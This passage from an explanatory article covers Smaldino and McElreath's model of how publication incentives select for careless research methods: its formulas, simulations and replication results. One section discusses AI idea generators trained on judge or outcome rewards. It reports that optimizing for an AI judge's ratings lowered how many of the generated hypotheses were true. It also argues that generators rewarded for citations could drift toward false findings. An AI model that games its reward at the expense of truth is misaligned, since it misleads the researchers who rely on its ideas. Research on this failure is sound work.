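# The natural selection of bad science and AI idea generators rewarded by outcomes

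## What does "the natural selection of bad science" mean?

The natural selection of bad science is a hypothesis about why unreliable research methods survive in fields whose members have known about the problem for decades. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argued in *The natural selection of bad science* that when careers depend on how many papers a researcher publishes, the methods that yield more papers will spread, even if every researcher is honest and wants to find the truth. Careful work takes longer, and journals prefer studies that found something, so the methods that yield the most papers are likely to yield the most false findings too.

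The cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino and the evolutionary anthropologist Richard McElreath wanted to explain why poor statistical methods persist. Since at least the 1960s, statisticians have complained about misuse of the p-value (the usual measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) and about studies too small to detect the effects being investigated. The American Statistical Association published another set of corrective guidelines in March 2016. If misunderstanding were the only problem, half a century of explanation should have made some difference. Smaldino and McElreath concluded that the problem lies mostly in the incentives, and that removing the rewards for poor methods would do more than further guidelines.

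### How research methods meet Darwin's conditions

Natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive or reproduce, and offspring inherit it. Darwin's argument doesn't depend on genes, which he knew nothing about. Smaldino and McElreath apply it to science, with laboratories in place of animals and research habits in place of bodily traits.

Laboratories differ in how many participants they test, with one using forty and another four hundred, and in whether they choose their analysis before or after looking at the data.

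The variation matters because universities train many more PhDs than they can employ in permanent posts, and hiring committees need some way to choose. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, which found that the typical recruit had 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. These figures cover one discipline at one employer and don't establish why the number rose. Larger collaborations may explain part of it. The argument requires only that habits that produce more papers also improve the odds of getting a post.

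Laboratories inherit research methods in two ways. Graduate students learn how to do research in a supervisor's laboratory, and those who later start their own laboratories bring its habits with them. Researchers also copy successful laboratories, including ones whose members they have never met. Neither kind of copying is exact, but partial inheritance is enough for selection to work. A laboratory can stay careful for thirty years, but if its students publish too little to find academic jobs, its way of working ends when its head retires.

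### Why no one has to cheat

In a plain-language article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Smaldino grants that incompetence and fraud, the more familiar explanations for bad methods, both occur. But he doubts that either is the main cause, because scientists are generally clever people who want to learn about the world.

A further possibility is that researchers respond to incentives deliberately. Somebody notices that small, quick studies pay and starts running more of them. Smaldino and McElreath think this happens as well, and some metrics are very easy to game. They describe a demonstration in which researchers wrote six fake papers under a fake author's name, filled them with citations to their own work and posted them on a university server. Once Google had indexed the papers, the researchers' h-indices on Google Scholar rose dramatically. (A researcher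 has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.)

Selection can happen without any of this. Smaldino and McElreath compare it to the evolution of the giraffe's neck. Necks got longer over the generations because giraffes that happened to have longer necks got more food and left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched their necks. In the same way, the typical method in a field can get worse even if no researcher changes their method, because the people with faster and looser methods train more of the next generation.

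Sincere mistakes are subject to the same process. A false belief about statistics helps a researcher's career if it makes positive results more common and hurts it if it makes them rarer. Smaldino and McElreath observe that the misunderstandings that persist all seem to make positive results more likely, whereas ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions. This is a good point if it holds up, but their evidence is a single study of psychologists.

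The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also titled *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, liked the account partly because it takes some of the blame off individuals. Talk of p-hacking (trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result) makes the culprits sound like villains, so researchers who don't see themselves or their friends as villains conclude that their work must be fine. One commenter replied that scientists should still answer for sloppy logic, whatever their motives. The two views are compatible because the hypothesis explains why a method is common but leaves open who is responsible for a given paper.

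### What counts as a false finding

The argument depends on a few statistical terms, which are easier to tell apart with actual numbers. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* uses the example of a laboratory that tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False hypotheses | 45 | 855 | 900 |
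| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* (b) is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, here 0.1. *Power* (W) is the probability that a study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result. At a power of 0.8, the laboratory detects 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and misses 20. The *false-positive rate* (α) is the probability that a study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result. At the conventional 0.05, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses pass the test. The *false discovery rate* is the share of positive results that are false: 45 out of 125, or 36%. In symbols:

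false discovery rate = (1 − b)α / (bW + (1 − b)α)

The 5% is the share of false hypotheses that pass the test, but people often read it as the share of passing hypotheses that are false, which here is 36%. Colquhoun (2014) concludes in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* that anyone who claims a discovery at p = 0.05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

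The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumed power and base rate. If power falls to 0.3, which is common in neuroscience, the same laboratory gets 30 true positives and still 45 false ones, so 60% of its positive results are false. The base rate matters even more. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, a published reply to Colquhoun, kept his power and false-positive rate but assumed that 55% of tested hypotheses are true, which lowered the false discovery rate to about 5%. Smaldino and McElreath say that a field's base rate is currently impossible to calculate accurately, that it may be as high as 0.1 in some fields, and that it is probably much lower in many others. The 36% is best read as an illustration of how power, base rate and false-positive rate interact.

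Smaldino and McElreath use "power" to describe the whole process of inquiry, not only the statistical test. A laboratory that declared every hypothesis confirmed would have perfect power, since it would never miss a true one, but its false-positive rate would be 100%. In their model, a laboratory can keep its power high and its false positives low only by putting in effort, which measures rigour and slows output.

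Gelman objected to the framework's division of hypotheses into true and false. He would rather treat effects as larger or smaller and as varying from one situation to another. In the comments under his post, Smaldino and McElreath agreed that the dichotomy is unsatisfying, and Smaldino said they had used it as a rhetorical device. Gelman expected that a model with variable effects would reach similar conclusions, but he had not built one when he wrote this.

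### Publication bias and Campbell's law

The count so far covers everything the laboratory did, but readers of journals see much less because of *publication bias*, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Some of the bias comes from editors. Until shortly before 2016, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* refused to print failed replications of studies it had published. Some also comes from researchers, many of whom never submit a study that failed to support their hypothesis.

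Suppose journals accept all of the laboratory's positive results and none of its negative ones. The laboratory reached the right answer on 935 of its 1,000 hypotheses, but 855 of those answers are negative and go unpublished. The journals publish the 125 positive results, 45 of which are wrong.

A second laboratory tests the same hypotheses with the same power but fewer safeguards, so its false-positive rate is 0.2. It gets the same 80 true positives, along with 180 false ones. It publishes all 260 results, more than twice as many as the first laboratory, and 69% of them are wrong. It probably also finishes sooner. A committee that counts papers will prefer the second laboratory, even if nobody on the committee or in the laboratory intends anything bad.

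Smaldino and McElreath open their paper with the social scientist Donald Campbell's 1976 statement of the general problem. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator gets distorted, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's examples included factory quotas. A nail factory makes the largest nails it can if planners set its target by weight, and the smallest if they set it by number.

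Smaldino wrote for SPSP that metrics do damage even when individuals are determined to ignore them, because the practices of whoever happens to score well will spread anyway. This makes the evolutionary problem harder to escape than deliberate gaming of the numbers, as the factory managers did. Researchers who resolve not to chase publications protect their own work but have little effect on what the field looks like a generation later.

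Gelman doubted that careers really depend on the number of papers published. He wrote that just about anyone would prefer one paper in a top journal to five in lesser ones, and that the real goal is total impact. Smaldino and McElreath had anticipated a similar objection. They wrote that including journal prestige would change their model somewhat, mainly by adding selection for highly surprising results, and that such results are more likely to be false. This argument is reasonable, but they did not simulate it.

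Smaldino and McElreath did not claim that the evolutionary idea was new. Campbell wrote about variation and selective retention in human culture in 1965, a decade before his law. The philosopher Karl Popper gave his book *Objective Knowledge* the subtitle *An Evolutionary Approach*, and David Hull developed an evolutionary account of science in *Science as a Process* (1988). These writers wrote mostly about theories. Scientists propose many, testing and criticism eliminate most of them, and knowledge improves as a result. Smaldino and McElreath applied the same reasoning to methods. Whether a method survives depends on the career of the person who uses it, and this kind of selection does not necessarily improve anything.

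### AI systems that propose research

An idea generator is an AI system that proposes hypotheses or research projects, whether or not it also tests them. Most are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Developers can train one further by scoring the ideas it proposes and adjusting it to produce more ideas like the high scorers. The score can be a judgement of promise, which is an opinion of an idea before anyone has tested it. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), for instance, it comes from a debate among several AI agents. The score can also be an outcome reward, which is based on what later happened to an idea. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) takes the reward from experiments that the system runs. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, and Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in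 *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations. Since citations take years to arrive, both groups first train a reward model, a second AI system that learns from past papers to predict citations, and use its predictions to score new ideas.

The argument for rewarding outcomes is that judgments of an idea's promise predict them poorly. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers spend about 100 hours each carrying out an idea from either a human expert or an AI system. Reviewers' average score for the effectiveness of the AI ideas fell from 6.0 out of 10 before the work to 4.1 after it, while the human ideas stayed at about 4.8. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the difference in final scores between the two groups was not statistically significant. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, checked AI-written ideas against the papers that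 researchers went on to publish. Among ideas from a system that consulted the literature, those that an AI judge rated more novel tended to match less influential later work, or none (the correlation was −0.29). Jiang's measure favours ideas close to what others were already going to do, so it may undervalue truly original ones. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, who used claims about machine-learning experiments that they could check exactly against complete tables of results. They let an optimizer rewrite the instructions and workflow around a language model to raise an AI judge's ratings. The ratings went up, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46 to 68%. They ran the optimizer only once for this test, but the drop appeared with all three language models and both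 sets of tables.

Those results are a reason to reward what actually happened instead. But the outcomes that could be rewarded include positive results, publications and citations, which Smaldino and McElreath's honest laboratories were also competing for. An idea generator has no career or students, but its training makes whatever earned a high score more frequent, whether or not it earned the score by being true. The generator could therefore get worse, as the laboratories' methods did.

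## How does the model of competing labs work?

Smaldino and McElreath turned their argument into a computer simulation of a small scientific field. They reasoned that if the argument doesn't work even in theory, it can't be the right explanation for poor methods. A simulation can show whether the argument is consistent and which assumptions it needs, but not whether the process is happening in psychology or medicine.

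The field contains 100 labs, which compete only on how much they publish. Two numbers describe a lab's methods, its power (W) and its effort (e). Labs don't cheat, and they keep the same power and effort for as long as they exist. The initial labs all have a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 (on a scale from 1 to 100). Labs can repeat other labs' published studies, but Smaldino and McElreath left this out of the runs described here.

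### One time step

In each step of the simulation, every lab gets a chance to do one study. Then one lab closes and a new one opens.

The labs take their turns in random order. A lab starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log10(e)

so more careful labs start fewer studies. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in effort lowers the probability by 0.2. A lab with an effort of 1 starts a study in every step, a lab at 10 does so in 80% of steps, and a lab at 100 in 60%. At the starting effort of 75 the figure is 62.5%. The formula stands in for the extra time that rigorous work takes. Some careless work is laborious too, and Smaldino and McElreath suggest that readers who are bothered by this should replace the word "effort" with "rigour".

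When a lab starts a study, it draws a hypothesis at random, and the hypothesis is true with probability 0.1 (the base rate, b). No lab is better than another at picking true hypotheses.

Next comes the test. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a false one with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

For the starting labs, the false-positive rate is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.8 / 16 = 0.05. They therefore begin with the 80% power and 5% false-positive rate that researchers conventionally aim for when planning a study.

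In the model, journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. A lab earns one point for each published result, whether or not the finding is true, and its points accumulate for as long as it exists.

After all the labs have had their turn, the program picks ten at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten at random, and the one with the most points gets a "child", a new lab that takes the empty place. The child starts with no points and inherits its parent's power and effort. Each of these values that is allowed to vary has a 0.01 probability of mutating, in which case the program adds a random amount from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for effort and 0.01 for power. Mutations are as likely to make a lab more careful as less careful.

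In the written description, a lab closes before a new one is born, but the original program did these in the opposite order, so an old, productive lab could have a child in the same step in which it closed. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, found the discrepancy when they compared the original code with a version they had rebuilt from the description alone, and thought it minor. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged it in *Correction to: ‘The natural selection of bad science’* (2023), along with a coding error that affected only an experiment with replication.

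### Why power without effort raises false positives

The formula for α reflects a trade-off that any method of detection faces. A lab looking for an effect in noisy data must decide how strong a signal has to be before it counts. If the lab lowers this threshold, it will miss fewer of the true effects that give weak signals, but it will also mistake more noise for effects. To catch more true effects without more false positives, the lab needs more or better data, which takes time to collect. In the model, effort covers everything a lab does to keep false positives down at a given power.

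It is easier to see what effort does if the formula is rewritten in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1:

α / (1 − α) = [W / (1 − W)] / (1 + e)

The odds that a false hypothesis passes the test equal the odds that a true one passes, divided by 1 + e, where e is the lab's effort. At a power of 0.8, a true hypothesis passes at odds of 4 to 1. A false one passes at odds of 4 to 76 when effort is 75, which is the 5% above, and at odds of 4 to 2, or 67%, when effort is 1. Effort therefore determines how well a lab can tell true hypotheses from false ones, and raising power at a given effort makes the lab more likely to accept any hypothesis, true or false.

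In standard statistics, a larger sample normally improves power as well as reliability, but in the model a lab can cut its effort to the minimum and still detect 80% of true effects. Smaldino and McElreath admit that this is unexpected, but argue that researchers tend to reason as if their hypothesis were true and choose their methods accordingly. If the planned analysis finds nothing, they may try another one, or add participants and look again. These habits keep the chance of detecting a true effect high even when the study is small, but they also produce false positives.

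### How strongly the selection rule favours productive labs

Sampling ten labs and copying the one with the most points is a strong form of selection. The lab with the most points in the field has about a one in ten chance of being in the sample, and it is always copied when it is. The lab in the middle of the ranking is equally likely to be in the sample, but it is then copied only if the other nine all rank below it, which has about a 1 in 770 chance. The bottom nine labs can't be copied unless labs are tied.

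Points accumulate with age, so older labs have an advantage. Smaldino and McElreath consider this realistic, since established scientists are more influential. But in the long run, the speed at which a lab earns points matters more than its age, because every lab gets old if it survives. One of the 100 labs closes in each step, so a lab exists for 100 steps on average. In that time a lab with an effort of 75 publishes about eight papers, and a lab with an effort of 1 can publish as many in twelve steps.

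Each simulation ran for 1 million steps, and Smaldino and McElreath averaged the results over 50 runs for each combination of settings. One new lab was born at each step, and about 10,000 of the million new labs in each run differed slightly from their parent in effort or power.

### What happens when power evolves

In one experiment, effort stayed at 75 and only power could change. Both W and α rose to 1, so every study gave a positive, publishable result.

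The reason is visible in the chance that a study of a new hypothesis gives a positive result:

P = bW + (1 − b)α

The first term is the chance that the hypothesis is true and passes, and the second is the chance that it is false and passes. Raising W increases both. With the number of studies fixed by effort, a lab with a higher W therefore always publishes more. These are the values at an effort of 75 and a base rate of 0.1, calculated from the model's formulas:

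| Power (W) | False-positive rate (α) | Chance that a study is positive | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 36% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.185 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.608 | 84% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 90% |

The bottom row shows a lab that declares every hypothesis confirmed. Its tests don't filter out any false hypotheses, so 90% of its findings are false, the same share as among the hypotheses it tests.

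Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic, because no research group could get away with confirming everything it tested, and in practice nobody can raise power without limit. They included it to isolate one force before moving to a more plausible case. Institutions can measure some aspects of power, such as sample size, and insist on a minimum, but peer reviewers find false positives much harder to assess. The more plausible case therefore assumes that power stays high because somebody enforces it, and that labs can vary only in the care they take to avoid false positives.

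### What happens when effort evolves

In this experiment, power stayed at 0.8 and effort could change. As average effort fell sharply, the false-positive rate and the false discovery rate rose. At the minimum effort of 1, the false-positive rate is 0.67, the highest value the formula allows at this power.

The next table shows why, using one lab's expected output per time step at three levels of effort. Two of the levels are 75 and 15, which Smaldino and McElreath used to represent careful and careless labs in a simplified version of the model (the original paper misprints these as 0.75 and 0.15). The third is 1, the minimum. The outputs come from the model's formulas, with W = 0.8 and b = 0.1, not from simulations.

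| Effort (e) | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate (α) | Papers per step | True findings per step | False findings per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.67 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 88% |

The average number of papers a lab publishes per step is the chance that it starts a study times the chance that the study is positive. For the most careful of these labs, that is 0.625 × 0.125, or about 0.078. The lab with an effort of 15 has the same error rates as the less careful laboratory in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, so its studies are about twice as likely to be positive as the most careful lab's. It also starts studies about 22% more often, so it publishes two and a half times as many papers. The lab with an effort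 of 1 publishes 8.7 times as many as the most careful lab.

Mutations are small, however, so at the start selection acts on differences such as an effort of 75 against 74, not 75 against 1. By the same formulas, the lab at 74 publishes only 0.6% more. Over an average lifetime of 100 steps, that is a twentieth of a paper, while luck alone commonly moves a lab's total by two or three papers in either direction. Selection against effort is therefore very weak near the top of the scale, but it gets stronger as effort falls. A lab at 4 publishes about 12% more than a lab at 5, a difference that luck is unlikely to obscure for long.

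This probably explains why the false-positive rate can jump suddenly in single runs of the model, a pattern that the published averages hide. The statistician Adrian Barnett and two colleagues rebuilt the model in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) to study whether audits of labs would help. Before adding any audits, they ran the effort experiment 500 times for 800,000 steps each. In many runs the false-positive rate rose slowly from 0.05 for a long time and then jumped to 0.67. They call the jump a competitive spiral, in which labs that cut their effort force out the ones that haven't. Only one of the 500 runs escaped it. The jump came at different times in different runs, so the average of all the runs looks like a gradual decline in research quality. The smooth curves in the 2016 paper are also averages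 and may well hide the same jumps.

The result doesn't depend on the original code. Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model in a different programming language, and the programmer did not look at the original code until the first version was finished. In both the power experiment and the effort experiment, the final values came within 1% of the published ones. Smaldino and McElreath are co-authors of the replication, but joined only later, to discuss the results.

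### More true findings, but harder to find

The table also shows that the careless labs publish more true findings than the careful ones. The count per step rises from 0.050 at an effort of 75 to 0.061 at 15 and 0.080 at 1. This increase comes entirely from speed, because every lab detects 80% of the true hypotheses it tests and the careless labs test more of them.

As effort falls, the labs publish more true findings but far more false ones. For the whole field of 100 labs, an effort of 75 gives about eight papers per step, five of them true, and an effort of 1 gives 68 papers, eight of them true. Someone reading papers at random has to read about one and a half to find a true one when effort is 75, and eight and a half when it is 1. Since all the papers report a positive result, the reader can't tell which are true.

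How much a reader learns from a published positive result depends on the lab's effort. Before anyone tests it, a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. A positive result from a lab with an effort of 75 raises that chance to 64%, but one from a lab with an effort of 1 raises it only to 12%.

How bad this is depends on how hard it is to check a result. If people could easily and reliably check every published finding, the careless field might even be preferable, because it would produce 60% more true findings. The model has no such check. Its labs can only retest a published finding with the same imperfect methods, and in the runs described here they don't do even that. In many real fields, a proper check takes at least as many resources as the original study, so it is reasonable to assume that they have no easy check.

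### Does the model show that statistical power declines?

In the simulation in "The natural selection of bad science", rigour falls while statistical power either rises to 1 or stays fixed at 0.8. People often summarise the paper as showing that the pressure to publish selects for small, underpowered studies. Times Higher Education, for example, reported that it focuses on studies with too few subjects for reliable results. That description fits Smaldino and McElreath's survey of statistical power in published research, which is also in the paper, but not the simulation.

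Lower power would be a handicap in the model. At an effort of 75, a lab with a power of 0.5 gets positive results from only 6% of its studies, compared with 12.5% for a lab with a power of 0.8. It publishes half as many papers, and a smaller share of them are false (19% instead of 36%), because in this model a lab that accepts fewer hypotheses also accepts fewer false ones. The example in the previous section, in which lower power led to a worse literature, kept the false-positive rate at 5% as power fell, whereas in the model the false-positive rate falls with power.

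Part of the confusion comes from the paper, where Smaldino and McElreath write that researchers can publish more by running low-power studies, and that the model supports this in more detail. That sentence is about *statistical* power, which is a property of a particular test on a particular sample, whereas W covers the whole research process. A lab that tests twenty people and analyses the data in several ways may have low statistical power and a high W. The model would represent it as a lab with ordinary power and very little effort.

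Whether small studies benefit a lab depends on what else the lab does. Suppose a lab cuts its samples until its power falls from 0.8 to 0.3 but keeps strictly to the 5% threshold. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of its studies that give a positive result falls from 12.5% to 7.5%, so it needs to run 1.67 times as many studies to get as many positive results. In the model, a lab can speed up by at most 1.6 times, by lowering its effort from 75 to 1. Small studies alone would therefore roughly break even at these settings. They clearly benefit the lab when they are combined with flexible analysis, which raises the false-positive rate, or when they save far more time than the model allows.

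### Which assumptions does the decline need?

Smaldino and McElreath believe their interpretation is robust if negative results are harder to publish than positive ones, if lower effort increases a lab's output, or if both are true. They show no runs in which only one condition holds, but the claim is easy to check with the formulas.

Suppose that journals publish negative results with probability p, which is 0 in the original model. A lab's expected output per step is then

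papers = h × [P + p(1 − P)]

where P is the chance that a study gives a positive result. Setting p to 1 removes the bias against negative results. Setting h to 1 for every lab removes the effect of effort on speed. The table gives the output of a lab with an effort of 75 and a lab with an effort of 1 in each case. As before, the figures are calculated from the model's formulas with W = 0.8 and b = 0.1.

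| Conditions in force | Papers per step at e = 75 | Papers per step at e = 1 | Advantage of the careless lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals reject negative results, and less effort means more output | 0.078 | 0.68 | 8.7 times |
| Journals reject negative results, but effort has no effect on speed | 0.125 | 0.68 | 5.4 times |
| Journals accept all results, but less effort means more output | 0.625 | 1 | 1.6 times |
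| Journals accept all results, and effort has no effect on speed | 1 | 1 | None |

The claim holds for effort. Either condition alone gives careless labs an advantage. When both are absent, every lab publishes one paper per step whatever its methods, so neither careless nor careful labs have an advantage, and effort drifts up and down by chance.

The bias against negative results contributes more than speed does, at least with these settings. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) provides simulation evidence for the role of this bias. It uses a modified model in which careful work takes no longer than careless work, but labs need research grants. When journals published only positive results and funders awarded grants at random or to the labs with the most publications, the false discovery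 rate kept rising. Careful labs could compete only when journals published negative results at nearly the same rate as positive ones. The formula helps explain why. If journals accept half of all negative results and effort has no effect on speed, the lab with an effort of 1 still publishes 1.5 times as much as the lab with an effort of 75. If they accept 90%, it publishes 6% more, which can still matter because selection acts over a very long time.

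The size of the speed effect alone is less certain, because the figure of 1.6 depends directly on the constant 0.2 in the formula for h. Smaldino and McElreath chose that constant without measuring it, and describe it as fairly conservative. They also say that their results hold for any formula in which more effort means fewer studies, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the constant, though its size does. With a constant of 0.1, speed alone would give the careless lab a 1.2-fold advantage. With 0.5, the largest value that keeps the probability from going below zero anywhere on the scale, the advantage would be 16-fold. Smaldino and colleagues say they left the speed effect out of the later model partly because this constant is hard to calibrate.

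The claim does not hold for the power experiment. Power has no effect on how many studies a lab starts, so if journals accepted every result, a lab with a power of 1 would publish as much as a lab with a power of 0.8. W rises to 1 only because of the bias against negative results.

### What does the model leave out?

Smaldino and McElreath describe their aim as "illustrative rather than exploratory", and the model is far simpler than any real field. Reviewers never reject a paper for being wrong, and labs never run out of money. Labs succeed only by publishing, and every new finding counts the same, however important or surprising. Smaldino and McElreath stress that real careers also depend on factors such as the quality of a researcher's work and the esteem of colleagues, which in some fields may counteract the pressure for volume. All labs also have the same expected lifespan, whereas many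 scientists leave research soon after their doctorate. They argue that this makes the model conservative. If people leave for reasons unrelated to publishing, they only add noise, and if they leave because they published too little, selection is stronger in reality than in the model.

A more serious omission is skill in choosing hypotheses. Every lab draws from the same pool, in which one hypothesis in ten is true, so a lab can't compete by having better ideas. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) later modeled labs that can put effort into theory to find hypotheses that are more likely to be true, with more hopeful results.

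The 2016 paper also lacks a full sensitivity analysis, which would systematically vary the model's settings to see which ones affect the results. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge this and published their code so that others could do the analysis. For example, they kept the base rate at 0.1 throughout. Barnett and colleagues call that figure speculative and point out that it would be closer to 0.5 for treatments that have already reached phase III clinical trials, which are large, late-stage trials.

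The base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, strongly affects selection. By the model's formulas, a lab with an effort of 1 publishes about 19 times as much as a lab at 75 when one hypothesis in a hundred is true, 8.7 times as much when one in ten is, and 2.8 times as much when half are. Careless labs publish more false positives, so their advantage shrinks when fewer hypotheses are false. Some advantage remains even if every hypothesis is true, because careless labs are still 1.6 times as fast. Smaldino and colleagues repeated the simulations of their modified model with a base rate of 0.5 and found a similar pattern with lower false discovery rates. They also tried a gentler selection rule, in which any lab could have a child with a probability proportional to its number of papers, and the results were only slightly less dramatic. These tests are only partial evidence about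 the original model, because they used a different one.

The decline stops where it does partly because the model doesn't let effort fall below 1. At that level, a lab's methods still distinguish slightly between true and false hypotheses, and the false discovery rate levels off at 88%. If effort could fall to zero, α would equal W, and a positive result would carry no information about whether the hypothesis was true.

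The model does not estimate how fast methods decline. The graph of the power experiment covers 100,000 steps, and the graph of the effort experiment covers a million. If 100 steps correspond to a lab lifetime of thirty years, a million steps correspond to 300,000 years. This is not a forecast, since the pace depends on how often child labs differ from their parents and by how much. Smaldino and McElreath chose values for these and the other settings that they considered reasonable, and tried to err against their own hypotheses. They expect that copying between existing labs, which the simulation leaves out, would speed up the decline.

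## Why does replication not stop the decline?

Scientists rely on replication, repeating an earlier study to see whether its result holds up, to correct published errors. The simulations described so far include no replication, so careless labs face no penalty for false findings. Smaldino and McElreath therefore added replication to the model, with settings that heavily favoured it, but effort still fell to the minimum.

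### What happened when labs could check each other

In this version, a lab that starts a study repeats a published finding with probability r, its replication rate, and otherwise tests a new hypothesis as before. It picks the finding at random and tests it with its own power and effort, so a careless lab also replicates carelessly. Journals publish every replication, whether or not it confirms the original. Labs gain and lose points as follows:

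| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The lab publishes a new positive finding | +1 |
| The lab publishes a replication, whatever the result | +0.5 |
| A replication confirms one of the lab's own findings | +0.1 |
| A replication fails to confirm one of the lab's own findings | −100 |

The penalty for one failed replication cancels roughly thirteen lifetimes of work for a lab with an effort of 75, which publishes about eight new findings in an average lifetime. Smaldino and McElreath conceded that this may look unrealistically harsh, but cited evidence that researchers who retract a paper also lose citations to their earlier work. They stressed that they were not recommending such punishment, because good research sometimes fails to replicate. The model's formulas imply that 47% of replications fail even when every lab has an effort of 75, because 36% of the published findings are false and replications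 miss a fifth of the true ones.

In one set of runs, labs initially devoted 1% of their studies to replication, which matches estimates for psychology. The replication rate could evolve along with effort, but effort still collapsed. These runs contained a coding error, but effort also collapses in the corrected version, described below.

Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether enforcing a much higher replication rate would stop the decline. They held the rate at 25% in some runs and 50% in others (the paper's table of settings lists 20% instead of 25%). Effort fell more slowly, but it still reached its minimum.

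Replication slows the decline partly by narrowing the gap in points between careless and careful labs, even without punishment. A lab earns half a point for every replication it publishes, however careful its methods are. Leaving aside penalties and bonuses, a lab with an effort of 1 earns 8.7 times as many points as one with an effort of 75 when nobody replicates, 4.6 times as many when a quarter of studies are replications, and 3 times as many when half are.

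### The labs that don't get caught

To find out why such a heavy penalty failed, Smaldino and McElreath built a simpler version of the model without evolution. Half the labs had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15, and all had a power of 0.8. The labs worked without replication for ten time steps, to build up a literature, and then replicated at a set rate for another 100 steps, the average lifetime of a lab. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for each replication rate and compared the labs' total points.

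Without replication, the careless labs were clearly ahead. As replication became more common, the average careful lab could overtake the average careless one, because its findings failed replication less often. But some careless labs avoided failed replications, either because they happened to publish few false findings or because nobody retested the false ones. These labs had the highest totals. Smaldino and McElreath argue that modern science rewards the very top labs far more than those with respectable records, so the methods of these few careless labs spread.

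The model's formulas show how this works when 1% of studies are replications:

| | Careful lab (effort 75) | Careless lab (effort 15) |
|---|---|---|
| New findings published in 110 steps | 8.5 | 22 |
| Chance of having no failed replication | 84% | 52% |
| Average points, including penalties | −8 | −44 |
| Typical points if no replication fails | 9 | 22 |

On average, careful labs do much better. But about half of the careless labs escape punishment, and these finish with more than twice as many points as careful labs that escape it.

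### How far this depends on choosing the best of ten

Selection copies the top lab in a sample of ten, so a lab's chance of finishing first matters more than its average points. In the example above, about a quarter of all labs are careless ones that escaped. A sample of ten contains at least one of them about 95% of the time, and when it does, one of them nearly always wins. If the program compared one careful lab with one careless lab, the careless one would win only about 57% of the time. If it copied methods according to their average points, the careful labs would win.

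The argument also depends on replication being rare. If the labs in the simplified model made 10% of their studies replications, by the same arithmetic about 18% of careful labs would escape punishment, but fewer than 1% of careless ones would. Those few careless labs would still have the highest scores in the field, but most samples of ten wouldn't include any of them, so a careful lab would nearly always win. Smaldino and McElreath write that some labs will avoid being caught unless every published study is replicated several times. That is true, but a few lucky labs can drag down a field only if selection is extreme enough to pick them out.

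This leaves the runs with 25% and 50% replication unexplained. The likely reason is the size of the literature. The full simulation keeps the million most recent published results, and labs choose which of them to replicate at random. At a replication rate of 50%, the field initially publishes about 35 papers per step, so a million papers go back about 28,000 steps, or 280 lab lifetimes. Nearly every replication then tests a finding from a lab that closed long ago and can no longer be punished. An open lab is therefore much less likely to be punished than in the simplified model, where all the labs are still open. This is an inference from the paper's description of the program. Smaldino and McElreath's own explanation is based on the top scorers.

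The model is unfair to replication if many of the results it replicates come from labs that have already closed. Smaldino and McElreath cite a finding that 90% of replications in psychology target work less than ten years old, whose authors mostly still have careers to protect. The simulated audits by Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem because they examine the records of labs that are still open.

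Other models don't settle how much the selection rule matters. Stewart and Plotkin kept the 100-point penalty but had labs copy one another in pairs, based on average points, and replication alone still failed to preserve careful methods. But their 100 labs drew replications from a literature of 100,000 studies, so punishment was probably rare in their model too. Their mathematical analysis supports the idea that the size of the literature matters. In a version where labs can also improve their choice of hypotheses, careful methods survive under a wider range of conditions when the literature is small relative to the number of labs. Smaldino and colleagues' gentler selection rule from 2019 is less informative here because their model has no replication.

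### What a replication tells the reader

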